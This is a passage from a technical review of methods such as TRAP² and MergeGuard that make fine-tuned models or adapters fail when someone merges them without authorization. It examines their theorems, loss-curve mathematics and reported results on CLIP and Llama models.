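Fine-tuning can raise the score to 4 in many ways. One update leads to u = v = 2. Another leads to u = −20 and v = −0.2, which have the same product. The two models are equally good at s = 1, but they behave very differently as s increases from 0 to 1.

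| Scale s | Score, first update | Loss | Score, second update | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.19 | −2.98 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.10 | −3.80 | 3.82 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 0.05 | −1.48 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 0.00 | 57.40 | 0.00 |

With the second update, u turns negative at s ≈ 0.05, but v doesn't turn negative until s ≈ 0.83. Between those scales the two weights have opposite signs, and the model gives wrong answers with high confidence.

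The example has two limits. The second update still works at s = 2, because a product of two weights can't change sign often enough to fail on both sides of s = 1. Deeper networks have more freedom. The second solution is also the first with u multiplied by −10 and v divided by −10, a cancelling pair of the kind that PaRaMS and MergeLock use. In a model this small, this kind of rescaling can turn any solution with a score of 4 into any other. In larger networks, training can produce a ridge by other means, and for an adapter on a frozen base it usually has to.

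### Re-scaling as a stand-in for merging

During training, TRAP² re-scales the update instead of merging it with anything. Jang and colleagues call re-scaling a "lightweight proxy" for merging. With this proxy, the publisher doesn't have to guess what other people will merge the update with or which method they will use. Its accuracy depends on what a merge does to an update besides changing its strength.

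In the ideal case, it does nothing else. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, define a property that makes this precise. Take several tasks with no inputs in common, and let x be an input from task t. The property holds if

f(x; W₀ + s₁·ΔW₁ + … + s_N·ΔW_N) = f(x; W₀ + s_t·ΔW_t)

where f is the model's output. On its own task, each update then behaves as if the others were absent. A publisher who tests an update at s = 1/8 would know exactly how it performs in an eight-way average.

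Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this equation on pairs of ordinary updates to CLIP by counting how often its two sides gave different predictions. Disagreement was rare near the base model and grew when both scales went above 1. So the proxy should be good for averages of ordinary updates and worse for merges at high strength.

The property probably holds less accurately for protected updates. If it held for them, a protected update would not affect its partners' tasks, but Jang and colleagues often found that their pairwise merges hurt performance on those tasks.

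Merging methods also don't apply one clean scale. Bui, Le Van and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space*, measure how far a merged update has drifted from one of the originals along that original's own direction. A small change to their formula gives an effective scale:

s_eff = (ΔW_merged · ΔW) / ‖ΔW‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ‖ΔW‖ is the length of the update. In the earlier three-weight example, plain averaging gives update P an effective scale of 0.4 instead of 0.5, because Q points slightly against it. Task arithmetic at s = 0.8 gives 0.64. TIES gives 0.2 even if the merger applies the result at full strength, because it replaces P's second entry with a large one of the opposite sign.

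Bui and colleagues merged seven fully fine-tuned ViT-L/14 models and measured this drift across all tasks and layers. Very large values were far more common than in a bell curve. The effective scale may therefore differ a lot from layer to layer, whereas TRAP² trains with a single s for the whole update. But their measure also grows with the squared length of the update, so some of the large values could come from layers that fine-tuning changed more.

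The rest of a merged update comes from the partners and lies at right angles to the protected update. If N updates have equal length and are perpendicular to each other, merging them all at scale s adds a sideways shift of s·√(N−1) update lengths. In an average of eight models, this shift is 0.33, which is smaller than the 0.875 change in the protected update's own scale, from 1 to 0.125. When someone adds all eight at full strength, the protected update stays at s = 1 and the sideways shift is 2.65 update lengths. TRAP² training evaluates only points on the line through W₀ and the current weights, so nothing in the objective directly makes the model fail after such a merge. Protection in that case depends on the trained failure carrying over to other directions.

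There is some evidence that moving a model along its own update changes the effect of adding other updates far more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. In *Watch Where You Linearize*, Hidekel and Raviv (2026) studied how a fine-tuned CLIP model's outputs change when another task's update is added at a scale of 0.2. They predicted the change from derivatives and scored each prediction by its cosine with the real change, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Derivatives taken at the fine-tuned model scored 0.949. Those taken one update length away in a random direction scored 0.945, but those taken at the base model, which is equally far away, scored only 0.122.

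Random directions are a weak test, however, because merging adds other people's updates. When Hidekel and Raviv moved the same distance within the space that the other tasks' updates span, the score fell to 0.665. Partner updates therefore matter too, though less. All of these models were ordinary, so the results don't show whether protected ones behave the same way.

*MergOPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates merging more fully than re-scaling does, but uses the simulation to help models survive merging. Its optimiser shifts the weights during fine-tuning in ways that imitate the addition of other models, and trains the model to cope with the worst of these shifts. In merges of seven models, this gave an average relative improvement of 3.5% over standard fine-tuning. A publisher could in principle train a model to fail under the same shifts instead, which would cover merging at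 full strength, a case that re-scaling leaves out.

### What the theorems establish

Jang and colleagues support TRAP² with three theorems. One is about scaling an update down. Plot the loss L against the scale, and suppose that its second derivative is at least μ everywhere between s and 1, so that the curve bends upwards. Suppose too that the slope at s = 1 is no steeper than ε in either direction. Then

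L(s) − L(1) ≥ (μ/2)·(1 − s)² − ε·(1 − s)

The proof integrates the second derivative twice, starting from s = 1. With μ = 4 and ε = 0.1, averaging two models (s = 0.5) raises the loss by at least 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and averaging eight (s = 0.125) raises it by at least 1.53 − 0.09 = 1.44. Because the loss is a logarithm, these increases multiply the typical probability of the right answer by about 0.64 and 0.24.

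The mathematics is right, but it assumes a large μ, which is what TRAP² is supposed to create. Any update with a large μ would degrade in this way, however it was trained, and no result shows that minimising J produces a large μ. Jang and colleagues' plots show the loss of protected updates rising as s drops below 1, which is good evidence of fragility. But the plots measure this rise directly, so a lower bound on it adds little.

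Another theorem concerns collateral damage. Someone averages a partner's update with a second update, and D is the distance between the two. On the partner's own task, the loss rises by at least

(μ/8)·D² − (ε/2)·D

Here ε limits the size of the gradient at the partner's update, and μ is a weighted average of the curvature between that update and the midpoint. With μ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a distance of 4 guarantees a rise of 0.8, and a distance of 8 guarantees 3.6. No rise is guaranteed below D = 4ε/μ, which is 0.8 with these values.

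μ is defined as the remainder in a Taylor expansion, the part of the change in loss that the slope doesn't explain. If the gradient at the partner's update is zero, the two sides of the formula are equal by definition for any pair of updates, so it doesn't predict that distant updates do more harm. If a merge helped the partner, μ would be negative. J gives no reason to expect a positive μ, because it contains only the publisher's own data and no term for anyone else's task.

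Jang and colleagues compared the distance between the protected and unprotected adapters in 56 pairs with the rise in loss at each pair's midpoint, and found a correlation of about 0.75. That is fairly strong, but the pairs come from only eight tasks and each protected adapter appears in seven pairs, so a few protected adapters that were both unusually large and unusually harmful could produce much of the correlation. The correlation also doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of curvature.

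The remaining theorem says that training settles down. If the publisher uses plain stochastic gradient descent with a small step size η for T steps, then at the best of those steps the expected squared gradient of J is at most

2·(J_start − J_min)/(η·T) + K·η·σ²

where K limits how fast the gradient can change and σ² is the noise from random batches and scales. With a suitable η, this bound shrinks as T grows. It is useful only if J_min, a lower limit on J, is finite.

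That assumption needs a justification, because J subtracts a cross-entropy loss, which goes to infinity as the probability of the right answer goes to zero. In the two-weight model, suppose u = −t and v = −4/t. The score at s = 1 is 4 for every t, but the loss at s = 0.5 rises from 3.8 at t = 20 to 23.8 at t = 100. Training can therefore reduce J without limit by increasing t, which makes the bound useless.

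The architecture of the models in the experiments probably prevents this. CLIP normally scores a label by the cosine between an image vector and a text vector, multiplied by a fixed factor of about 100. All scores therefore lie between about −100 and 100, so with 196 labels the loss can't exceed about 205, and at λ = 0.01, J can't fall below about −4. Llama's scores are also limited, because it rescales its final vector to a standard size before applying an output matrix that the adapter doesn't change. For a network without such a step, a publisher could restore the assumption by capping the second loss.

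Two smaller gaps remain. First, the theorem doesn't cover AdamW, the optimizer Jang and colleagues used, which adapts the step size for each weight. It also doesn't cover adapter training, which changes B and A rather than ΔW directly. Second, even where the theorem applies, a small gradient only means that training has nearly stopped changing J, so the update may not be fragile at the point where training stopped.

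### Why the collapse needs a non-linear model

The loss of a protected update can rise as s falls from 1, but whatever the publisher does, it must return to the base model's loss, L(0), when s reaches 0.

This fact limits what the down-scaling theorem can explain. A curve is convex if it never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. If L is convex from 0 to 1, then

L(s) ≤ (1 − s)·L(0) + s·L(1)

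and no scale in between can be worse than the worse of the two ends. For the two-weight model at s = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.17. The first update has a loss of 0.10 there, within the limit, and the second has 3.82. A curve that climbs above the base model's loss and then returns to it must bend downwards somewhere, so it isn't convex over the whole range.

The theorem's condition, a second derivative of at least μ, makes the loss curve convex between s and 1. The condition can hold close to s = 1, so it may well cover an average of two models. If it held all the way down to s = 0, scaling the update down could never raise the loss above L(0), the base model's loss. But merges with a TRAP² update often score below zero-shot accuracy, which suggests that the real curves rise well above L(0). In the two-weight model, the condition fails at s = 0.5, almost exactly where the damage is greatest,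 because the second derivative there is about −49.

A model that is linear in its weights can't have a ridge at all. Its scores change in a straight line as s changes:

f(x; W₀ + s·ΔW) = f(x; W₀) + s·g(x)

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so L is a convex function of s for every update, whatever the choice of λ or w(s). Such a model could still be fragile above s = 1, where a convex curve can rise.

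Accuracy in a linear model has a similar floor. If the model labels an image correctly at s = 0 and at s = 1, the correct label scores higher than every other label at both ends. The gaps between scores change linearly with s, so the correct label also scores highest everywhere in between. On car recognition, ViT-B/32 has a zero-shot accuracy of 59.4%, and the TRAP² adapter alone reaches 99.8%, so at least 59.2% of the images are labelled correctly at both ends. If the network were linear in its weights, accuracy could not fall below 59.2% at any scale in between.

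Linearity also limits how much merging can raise the loss. Averaging the weights of linear models averages their scores too, so the merged model's loss on a task is never higher than the average of the separate models' losses.

Research on why task arithmetic works has produced methods that make merging easier by reducing the curvature that TRAP² depends on. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of CLIP around the base model instead of CLIP itself. Merges of eight tasks improved from 71.4% to 76.5% on ViT-B/32 and from 85.1% to 88.5% on ViT-L/14. The survey *Model Merging* explains that ordinary fine-tuning adds curvature, which makes updates interfere when added together. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty to linearised fine-tuning to stop each update from changing the model's behaviour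 on other tasks.

The length of fine-tuning matters for a related reason. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) treats task arithmetic as an approximation to training on all the tasks at once, and argues that models with less fine-tuning perform worse alone but merge better. After a short run, an update is close to a plain gradient step from the base model, and a small gradient step lowers the loss. A small step along a protected update can raise it. In the two-weight model, as s rises from 0, the loss at first falls with the ordinary update but climbs steeply with the protected one. TRAP² encourages this rise because it trains on scales as small as 0.05.

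Real networks are non-linear enough for a ridge to exist. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied ordinary updates to the linear approximation of ViT-B/32, the eight-task merge scored only 57.1%, against 71.4% in the real network. The departure from linearity also starts early in fine-tuning. Hidekel and Raviv tracked how a CLIP model's outputs respond to another task's update during fine-tuning. Within about twenty steps, the response had turned more than 45 degrees from its direction at the base model. The angle levelled off by step 50, when the weights had covered only a fifth of their final distance. Yet ordinary updates mostly keep working when scaled down, so putting a ridge between the base model and the fine-tuned one takes an objective like J.

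## How well single-strength training holds up in ordinary merges

A ridge between the base model and the fine-tuned one is useful to a publisher only if it also spoils real merges, which rescale the publisher's update and add other people's. Jang and colleagues tested TRAP² on three image models and one language model. In the tests described here, the person merging the models has no training data, only a validation set of labelled examples for choosing how strongly to apply the updates.

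### The eight-task experiment

The image tests use eight classification tasks, two on satellite images and one each on car types, aircraft types, traffic signs, textures, handwritten digits and house numbers. For each task, Jang and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter and a TRAP² adapter, both of rank 16, on three versions of CLIP. Two of these, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, are transformers. The third, ConvNeXt, is a convolutional network, so it has no attention heads to rearrange.

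The protected adapters work well alone. On ViT-B/32 their average accuracy is 88.13%, against 88.12% for ordinary adapters. In the same order, the averages are 93.71% and 92.40% on ViT-L/14, and 90.66% and 90.61% on ConvNeXt. The largest loss on any single task is 2.6 points, on textures with ViT-B/32. Most of the gain on ViT-L/14 comes from aircraft, where accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1%. Jang and colleagues give one number per setting and no error bars, so it's hard to tell whether TRAP² caused that rise or the ordinary adapter had a poor run.

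They merged one protected adapter with seven ordinary adapters for the other tasks and measured average accuracy over all eight. They repeated this with each task's adapter as the protected one and averaged the eight results. A single coefficient set the strength of the whole merge. They tried values from 0.1 up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one that did best on the validation set. They stopped early if ten values in a row brought no improvement, but always tried 1.0.

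The merges used task arithmetic, TIES, DARE followed by TIES, and two newer methods, TSV and CART. Both newer methods use the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces ranked by size. TSV keeps the largest pieces of each update and makes the pieces from different updates perpendicular to each other before adding them. CART computes each fine-tuned model's difference from the average of all the fine-tuned models, instead of from the base model. It then keeps the largest pieces of each difference and adds them.

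Jang and colleagues also ran every method except task arithmetic in three spaces, or coordinate systems. Task arithmetic gives the same result in every space because it only adds updates and multiplies them by a constant. In Full space, the method works on the updates as they are. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) introduced KnOTS space, which puts all the updates side by side, finds one set of directions that they share, and merges the part that is specific to each. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space*, by Panariello, Marczak and colleagues (2025), introduced Core space, which builds the shared directions from the adapters' own thin matrices, so that eight rank-16 adapters become eight 128-by-128 matrices that convert back without loss.

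The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks for some of these merges.

| Model (zero-shot accuracy) | Merging method | All eight ordinary | One protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (42.48) | Task arithmetic | 48.27 | 23.12 |
| | TIES, Full space | 48.02 | 36.48 |
| | TSV, Core space | 55.01 | 24.45 |
| | CART, Full space | 49.55 | 41.32 |
| ViT-L/14 (60.63) | Task arithmetic | 62.91 | 33.62 |
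| | TIES, Full space | 67.91 | 53.16 |
| | TSV, Core space | 74.57 | 39.39 |
| | CART, Full space | 64.40 | 58.63 |
| ConvNeXt (54.56) | Task arithmetic | 49.20 | 14.72 |
| | TIES, Full space | 59.60 | 32.88 |
| | TSV, Core space | 65.84 | 15.30 |
| | CART, Full space | 60.07 | 46.97 |

Jang and colleagues tested 39 combinations of model, method and space. In every one, average accuracy with a protected adapter was below zero-shot accuracy, so the unchanged base model would have done better than the merge of eight adapters.

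### What the averages measure

How far a merge falls below zero-shot accuracy depends partly on the coefficients. At a coefficient of zero, a task-arithmetic merge is just the base model, so very small coefficients could always bring accuracy back to about 42.48% on ViT-B/32. The smallest coefficient Jang and colleagues tried was 0.1. At that value, task arithmetic applies the protected update at a tenth of its strength, which is within the range where TRAP² training raises the loss. TIES averages the updates instead of summing them, so the same coefficient can leave each update much weaker and the merged model closer to the base. This probably explains part of the gap between 36.48% for TIES and 23.12% for task arithmetic.

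CART's small drop may have a similar cause. The eight differences from the average sum to zero, so they cancel except for the pieces that CART discards. As Jang and colleagues describe the method, CART adds the remainder to the base model, which would keep its merges near the base with or without a protected adapter.

A better measure of what someone merging the models loses is the gain an ordinary merge would have brought. For task arithmetic on ViT-B/32, this gain is 5.79 points, much less than the 25.15-point gap between the ordinary and protected merges.

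Most of the eight-way merges also harmed the partner tasks, since the average fell by more than 12.5 points, the most that one task can account for. With task arithmetic on ViT-B/32, the seven partner tasks must have lost an average of at least 14 points. With CART on the same model, the average fell by only about eight points, which might come entirely from the protected task or from a loss of about eight points on every task.

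The results also vary a lot with the task. When Jang and colleagues merged ViT-B/32 adapters by task arithmetic, protecting the car adapter cut the average score to 13.36%, but protecting the aircraft adapter cut it only to 39.45%. The space in which adapters are merged can matter even more. On ViT-L/14, TIES merges that included the protected texture adapter scored 56.88% in Full space, 5.85% in KnOTS space and 60.19% in Core space. On ViT-B/32, merging the protected texture adapter by DARE and TIES in Core space scored 46.40%, which is 8 points below the merge without protection but still 4 points above the base model. A publisher who tests an adapter against one merging method therefore can't assume that merges by another method will fail as badly.

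Jang and colleagues always tried a coefficient of 1.0, so the eight-way tests include merges at full strength, a case that TRAP² training doesn't simulate. None of the protected merges did better on the validation set at 1.0 than at the coefficient they chose. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the failure carries over to points off the line that TRAP² trains on. Eight ordinary updates at full strength can also interfere badly with each other, and Jang and colleagues don't report how the ordinary merges scored at 1.0.

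### How much an ordinary merge would have gained

Ordinary merging worked badly in many of these tests. On ViT-B/32, task arithmetic raised average accuracy from 42.48% to 48.27%, while the separate adapters averaged 88.12%. Retention, the share of the fine-tuning gain that survives the merge, was therefore about 13%, and on ViT-L/14 it was 7%. On ConvNeXt, the ordinary merge scored about five points below the base model, so there was no gain for protection to remove.

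This weakness seems to be common among adapters. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* compares the intermediate results that updates for different tasks produce from the same inputs, and finds them very similar for fully fine-tuned models but much less similar for adapters. The suggested explanation is that a low-rank update can act on only a few directions, and these differ from task to task.

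Panariello and colleagues merged another set of ViT-B/32 adapters, for seven of the same tasks and one new task. Their task-arithmetic result works out to about 49.6% on the seven shared tasks, compared with 45.8% for the base model. So the low baseline isn't unique to Jang and colleagues' adapters.

Tests are more informative when an ordinary merge works well, because protection then has a large gain to remove. The best example among the adapters is TSV in Core space on ViT-L/14. Without protection, it reached 74.57% (44% retention). One adapter protected with TRAP² brought it down to 39.39%, about 21 points below the base model.

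Stronger merging methods than this one exist, though. In Panariello and colleagues' tests on ViT-B/32, the best results came from TSV in Core space with an added step called Iso-C, which evens out the sizes of the pieces in the merged update. The merged model kept 76.4% of the separate adapters' accuracy on average, compared with 63.8% for task arithmetic. Jang and colleagues didn't test Iso-C, and because it changes the strength of each piece separately, it isn't clear how a protected update would respond.

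One of the standalone scores also looks wrong. Jang and colleagues report 99.5% on cars for the ordinary ViT-B/32 adapter, while Panariello and colleagues report 74.0% for an adapter of the same rank on the same kind of layers. On most of the other shared tasks, the two sets of adapters are within about six points of each other. Telling 196 types of car apart is difficult, so a score near 100% may mean that some test images were also in the training data, although nothing in Jang and colleagues' paper confirms it. An error like this would affect ordinary and protected adapters alike, so the comparison between them probably still holds, but it would inflate the averages. With 74.0% on cars, the ordinary ViT-B/32 average would be about 85% instead of 88%.

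### The comparison with PaRaMS and MergeLock

For comparison, Jang and colleagues tested their adapter versions of PaRaMS and MergeLock. The two MergeLock versions broke the ViT-B/32 adapters even before merging, with average standalone accuracies of 6.25% and 4.16%. The two PaRaMS versions mostly preserved standalone accuracy, at 87.64% and 84.39%, but barely affected merging. Task arithmetic scored 48.29% and 48.10% with one PaRaMS adapter, compared with 48.27% without protection.

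These numbers confirm that rearrangement doesn't suit adapters, but not that TRAP² does more damage where rearrangement is possible. In Guo and colleagues' merges of full ViT-B/32 checkpoints, both methods cut accuracy on the protected task to about 5%. Jang and colleagues also tested TRAP² on full checkpoints, but didn't include PaRaMS or MergeLock in that test.

No other group appears to have published a replication of the TRAP² results. TRAP² is also not among the defences that Guo and colleagues describe and attack in their June 2026 paper.

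### Pairs of adapters and full checkpoints

Most people who merge adapters probably combine two or three, not eight. Jang and colleagues merged all 56 pairs of a protected ViT-B/32 adapter and an ordinary adapter for a different task, with both scales set to 0.8. Accuracy on the protected task dropped sharply in every pair, and accuracy on the partner's task often fell too. Because these results show accuracy on each task separately, they are the most direct evidence that the person merging the adapters doesn't get the protected skill.

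They also moved gradually from one adapter to the other, with scales of 1 − β and β, and found a collapse across a broad middle range of β. When they applied each protected adapter alone at a scale of 1/N, all eight failed once N reached 2.

None of these pairwise tests applies both adapters at full strength. This is an important gap in the evidence because anyone merging two adapters can easily try a full-strength merge.

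The pairwise results hold for two variants of LoRA. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a base model stored in four bits per weight, and DoRA treats the size and direction of the weights separately. With both variants, the protected adapters performed as well as ordinary ones when used alone, but their performance collapsed in the middle of the path to a partner. Jang and colleagues tested only one pair of tasks, traffic signs and cars, protecting each in turn.

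In the full fine-tuning experiments, which trained the whole image encoder of ViT-B/32, standalone accuracy averaged 87.37% with TRAP² and 87.60% without it. Protection reduced the average accuracy of the eight-way merge from 49.96% to 28.48% with task arithmetic, from 62.42% to 38.18% with TSV, and from 61.03% to 42.12% with CART. The unprotected TSV and CART merges beat the base model's zero-shot accuracy of 42.48% by about 20 points, so they are better tests of protection than most of the adapter merges on ViT-B/32. All three protected merges again scored below the base model, although CART was within half a point of it.

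Even so, these full checkpoints were unusually hard to merge. Their ordinary task-arithmetic merge beat the base model by only 7.5 points. When Guo and colleagues merged fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models the same way, the merge averaged 68.0% on the seven tasks both studies include, about 22 points above the base model. Heavier fine-tuning could explain the difference. TRAP² might do less harm to merges of models that combine more easily, but nobody has tested this.

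### The language model test

The evidence on language models comes from Llama-3.1-8B and two sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K, which has school-level problems that take several steps, and ASDiv, which has simpler ones from elementary school. Jang and colleagues trained an ordinary and a protected adapter for each set, then moved from a protected adapter for one set to an ordinary adapter for the other. They counted an answer as correct only if the final number matched exactly.

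The protected adapters did about as well alone as the ordinary ones, but in the merges, accuracy on both sets collapsed over a wide range of scales. Jang and colleagues show what the merged models wrote at the midpoint, where each adapter has half its strength. In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Both GSM8K adapters gave the right answer, $18, and so did a merge of the two ordinary adapters. The merge with the protected GSM8K adapter wrote only hash signs, which mark the final answer in the training data. The merge with the protected ASDiv adapter repeated a meaningless mix of Latin letters and Chinese characters. The two merges failed in the same ways on an ASDiv question about pieces of gum.

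The merged models lose the ability both to write sentences and to do arithmetic. This makes the protection effective but also obvious, because anyone who reads a single answer will see that the merge has failed.

Jang and colleagues tested language models on only two similar mathematics tasks, using one 8-billion-parameter model. This is a narrow basis for claims about language models, and they list broader testing as future work. They merged only pairs and only by interpolation, so TIES, DARE and TSV remain untested on protected language adapters.

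TRAP² has been tested least on language adapters, which matters because ordinary language adapters can merge very well. Panariello and colleagues merged six adapters for Llama 3 8B, all trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Task arithmetic kept 90.4% of the separate adapters' accuracy on average, and TSV in Core space kept 94.2%. The six tasks are closely related, which makes merging easier, and the percentages include what the base model could already do. Still, someone merging language adapters may have much more to gain than someone merging the ViT-B/32 adapters.

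### Training time

Each training step took TRAP² an average of 1.72 times as long as ordinary training, with a range of 1.68 to 1.82 across the eight ViT-B/32 adapters. Total time also depends on the number of steps, so Jang and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach the same accuracy on validation images. TRAP² was faster on five of the eight tasks. It reached the target for aircraft in 5.4 minutes, against 33.1 for ordinary training. Its worst result was on cars, where it took 140 minutes against 37.5.

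Both extremes are partly due to the choice of target, which was the lower of the two methods' best accuracies. The method with the lower best accuracy therefore had to reach its peak, while the other only had to pass that level. On cars, ordinary training peaked at 100.00% and TRAP² at 99.94%, so the 140 minutes is how long TRAP² took to reach its peak. A slightly lower target might have given a much smaller gap.

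The sixfold speed-up on aircraft probably overstates TRAP²'s advantage. In the timing test, the ordinary aircraft adapter peaked at 38.1% on validation images, but in the main experiment it scored 51.7% on test images. The TRAP² adapter scored about 52% in both. If the ordinary run in the timing test was a weak one, that weakness explains more of the speed-up than TRAP² does.

The ratio of 1.72 per step is a safer guide for a publisher, but it doesn't include the search for λ, the weight of the protection term. Jang and colleagues chose between two values of λ for each image adapter. A publisher who repeats this search trains every adapter twice, which takes about 3.4 times as long as one ordinary run with the same number of steps.

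## Spreading out an update or pushing it away from the base model

During training, TRAP² computes the model's loss with the update applied at other strengths and raises that loss. Two other methods also act during fine-tuning, but neither computes the loss of a re-scaled or merged model. MergeGuard tries to spread the update over more weights, and Anchor-Repulsive Fine-tuning makes the update larger. Both changes are intended to make merges fail.

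### How MergeGuard changes the weights

TIES and similar merging methods keep only the largest changes in each update, so an update made of many small changes should merge badly. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) uses this idea in a method called MergeGuard, which adds a penalty to fine-tuning and then edits the finished weights.

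The penalty is the sum of the squares of the weights, known as an L2 penalty:

loss = cross-entropy + α·‖W‖²

with α = 0.01. Squaring makes one large weight more expensive than several small ones. If two weights have to add up to 4, the pair (4, 0) costs 16 and the pair (2, 2) costs only 8, so training prefers to share the work between them.

However, the formula penalises the weights, not the update, and a concentrated update can produce evenly spread weights. Suppose the base weights are 1 and 3, and the new task requires them to add up to 6. The pair with the smallest L2 penalty is (3, 3), which puts the whole change on the first weight. A penalty on ‖W − W₀‖² would give (2, 4), which splits the change equally. The L2 penalty also pulls every weight towards zero, whether or not the task requires it to change, and this shrinkage becomes part of the update.

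After training, the publisher masks each layer in turn and measures how much accuracy drops. The 10% of layers that matter most stay as they are. In the remaining layers, the publisher selects the most important 10% of the weights, which is about 9% of the whole model if the layers are of equal size, and subtracts β times their update:

W_released = W − β·M⊙ΔW

M is 1 for selected weights and 0 for all others, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Chen and colleagues call β a small perturbation factor but set it to 1 in every experiment. For a selected weight, the formula then gives W − ΔW, which is W₀. If fine-tuning moved a selected weight from 0.50 to 0.56, its released value is 0.50 again.

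At the published setting, then, this step deletes some of the update's most important entries, roughly the reverse of what TIES does, and doesn't push any weight in a new direction. The standalone model can still work only if the remaining entries are enough for the task, which the L2 penalty is supposed to ensure.

Choosing which weights to prune is slow because the publisher has to test the model once per layer. On ViT-L/14, this took between 52 minutes and 9.3 hours depending on the dataset, while PaRaMS took about three minutes on the same model. MergeGuard also suits full checkpoints better than adapters, because deleting scattered entries from an adapter's product BA generally leaves an update that two thin matrices can't store.

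### What happens when someone merges a MergeGuard model

Chen and colleagues tested ViT-L/14 on eight image tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with task arithmetic as the merging method.

| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned, alone | MergeGuard, alone | Unprotected merge | MergeGuard merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes (SUN397) | 68.24 | 82.32 | 81.52 | 73.9 | 54.27 |
| Cars | 77.94 | 92.39 | 88.29 | 82.1 | 38.24 |
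| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 71.33 | 97.37 | 97.25 | 86.6 | 56.50 |
| Land use (EuroSAT) | 62.72 | 99.81 | 95.46 | 94.1 | 54.94 |
| House numbers | 58.45 | 98.11 | 96.82 | 87.9 | 47.28 |
| Traffic signs | 50.55 | 99.24 | 98.25 | 86.7 | 12.91 |
| Handwritten digits | 76.36 | 99.69 | 99.27 | 98.9 | 11.35 |
| Textures | 55.37 | 84.15 | 82.16 | 65.6 | 46.65 |
| Average | 65.12 | 94.14 | 92.38 | 84.5 | 40.3 |

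On every task, the merge with MergeGuard scores below the base model, so the person merging gains nothing on the protected task. The damage varies, with accuracy falling to about 12% on traffic signs and handwritten digits but ending up only eight points below the base model on land use.

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that protecting a model lowers its performance by less than 1.5%. The loss is within that limit on five of the eight tasks, but it is 2.0 points on textures, 4.1 on cars and 4.4 on land use. The average loss is 1.8 points.

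The ablation, which tests the penalty and the pruning separately, has lower standalone scores for the complete method than the main results on three tasks: 79.14% for everyday scenes, 92.16% for aerial scenes and 80.08% for textures. The merged scores are the same in both. With the lower standalone scores, the average loss is 3.0 points.

Other merging methods give different results for the same task. With plain averaging, the protected merge scores 76.63% on cars, almost the base model's accuracy, but only 4.98% on aerial scenes. With AdaMerging, which uses unlabelled images to choose a separate scale for each layer, it scores 72.27% on aerial scenes, slightly above the base model. With TIES, it scores 70.77% on everyday scenes, also above the base model. It does worse than the base model in the other 30 combinations of four merging methods and eight tasks.

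Chen and colleagues averaged each protected model with ordinary partner models for other tasks, one at a time. For six of the eight protected models, accuracy on the partner's task fell below 20% with every partner, and often to about chance. The exceptions were the texture and everyday-scene models. Averaging the protected texture model with an ordinary car model removed the protected skill, leaving texture accuracy at 54.4%, about the same as the base model's, but the merged model still scored 89.9% on cars.

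The language tests used Llama2-7B, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B. In these models, the publisher does not prune the token embeddings, the final normalisation layer or the output matrix. With protection, merging cut Gemma2's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 69.6% to 1.52%, and its score on HumanEval's programming problems from 64.02% to 21.34%. A task-arithmetic merge of Mistral fell from 75.7% to 0% on GSM8K. The merged models often skipped reasoning steps or made elementary calculation errors, and some of their programs contained infinite loops. These failures might go unnoticed at first, unlike those of the Llama merges with TRAP², which produced hash signs or mixed scripts.

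Chen and colleagues also merged two image generators, one trained on the cartoon *Naruto* and the other on paintings. When the *Naruto* model was protected, the merged model produced incoherent pictures instead of the character. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy scores, partly because the painting model could draw the character without merging.

### Why the merges might fail

Chen and colleagues explain these failures through the curvature of the loss. On their account, the penalty adds random, evenly spread noise to the update, which flattens the basin around the model. The pruning then rotates the update away from other people's updates. They estimate the extra loss of a merge of two models as

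ΔL ≈ s₁·s₂·‖ΔW₁‖·‖ΔW₂‖·(1 − cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the two updates, and they suggest that an angle above 30 degrees is enough to push the merged model out of the shared basin.

Ordinary updates contradict this. Ilharco and colleagues found that updates for different tasks are close to perpendicular, so φ is already near 90 degrees without any protection, yet these updates merge well. Pruning is unlikely to change the angle much, but it shortens the update. If the deleted entries held half of the update's squared length, the update would shrink to 71% of its original length, and the formula would predict a *smaller* extra loss from merging.

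The description of the penalty has problems too. An L2 penalty pulls weights towards zero predictably, so its effect isn't random noise. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues describe a protected model's basin as narrow valleys between sharp ridges, which is hard to reconcile with a flattened basin. They report no curvature measurements that could show which description is right.

In the ablation, the penalty alone lowers merged accuracy to 12.21% on traffic signs and 13.37% on handwritten digits, about the same as the full method. Pruning therefore adds almost nothing on these two tasks.

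On the other six tasks, the two steps reinforce each other. Unprotected merges average 81.7% on these tasks. The penalty alone lowers this to 75.6% and pruning alone to 73.4%, but together they lower it to 49.6%. This supports the claim that MergeGuard needs both steps, though it doesn't show that curvature is the reason.

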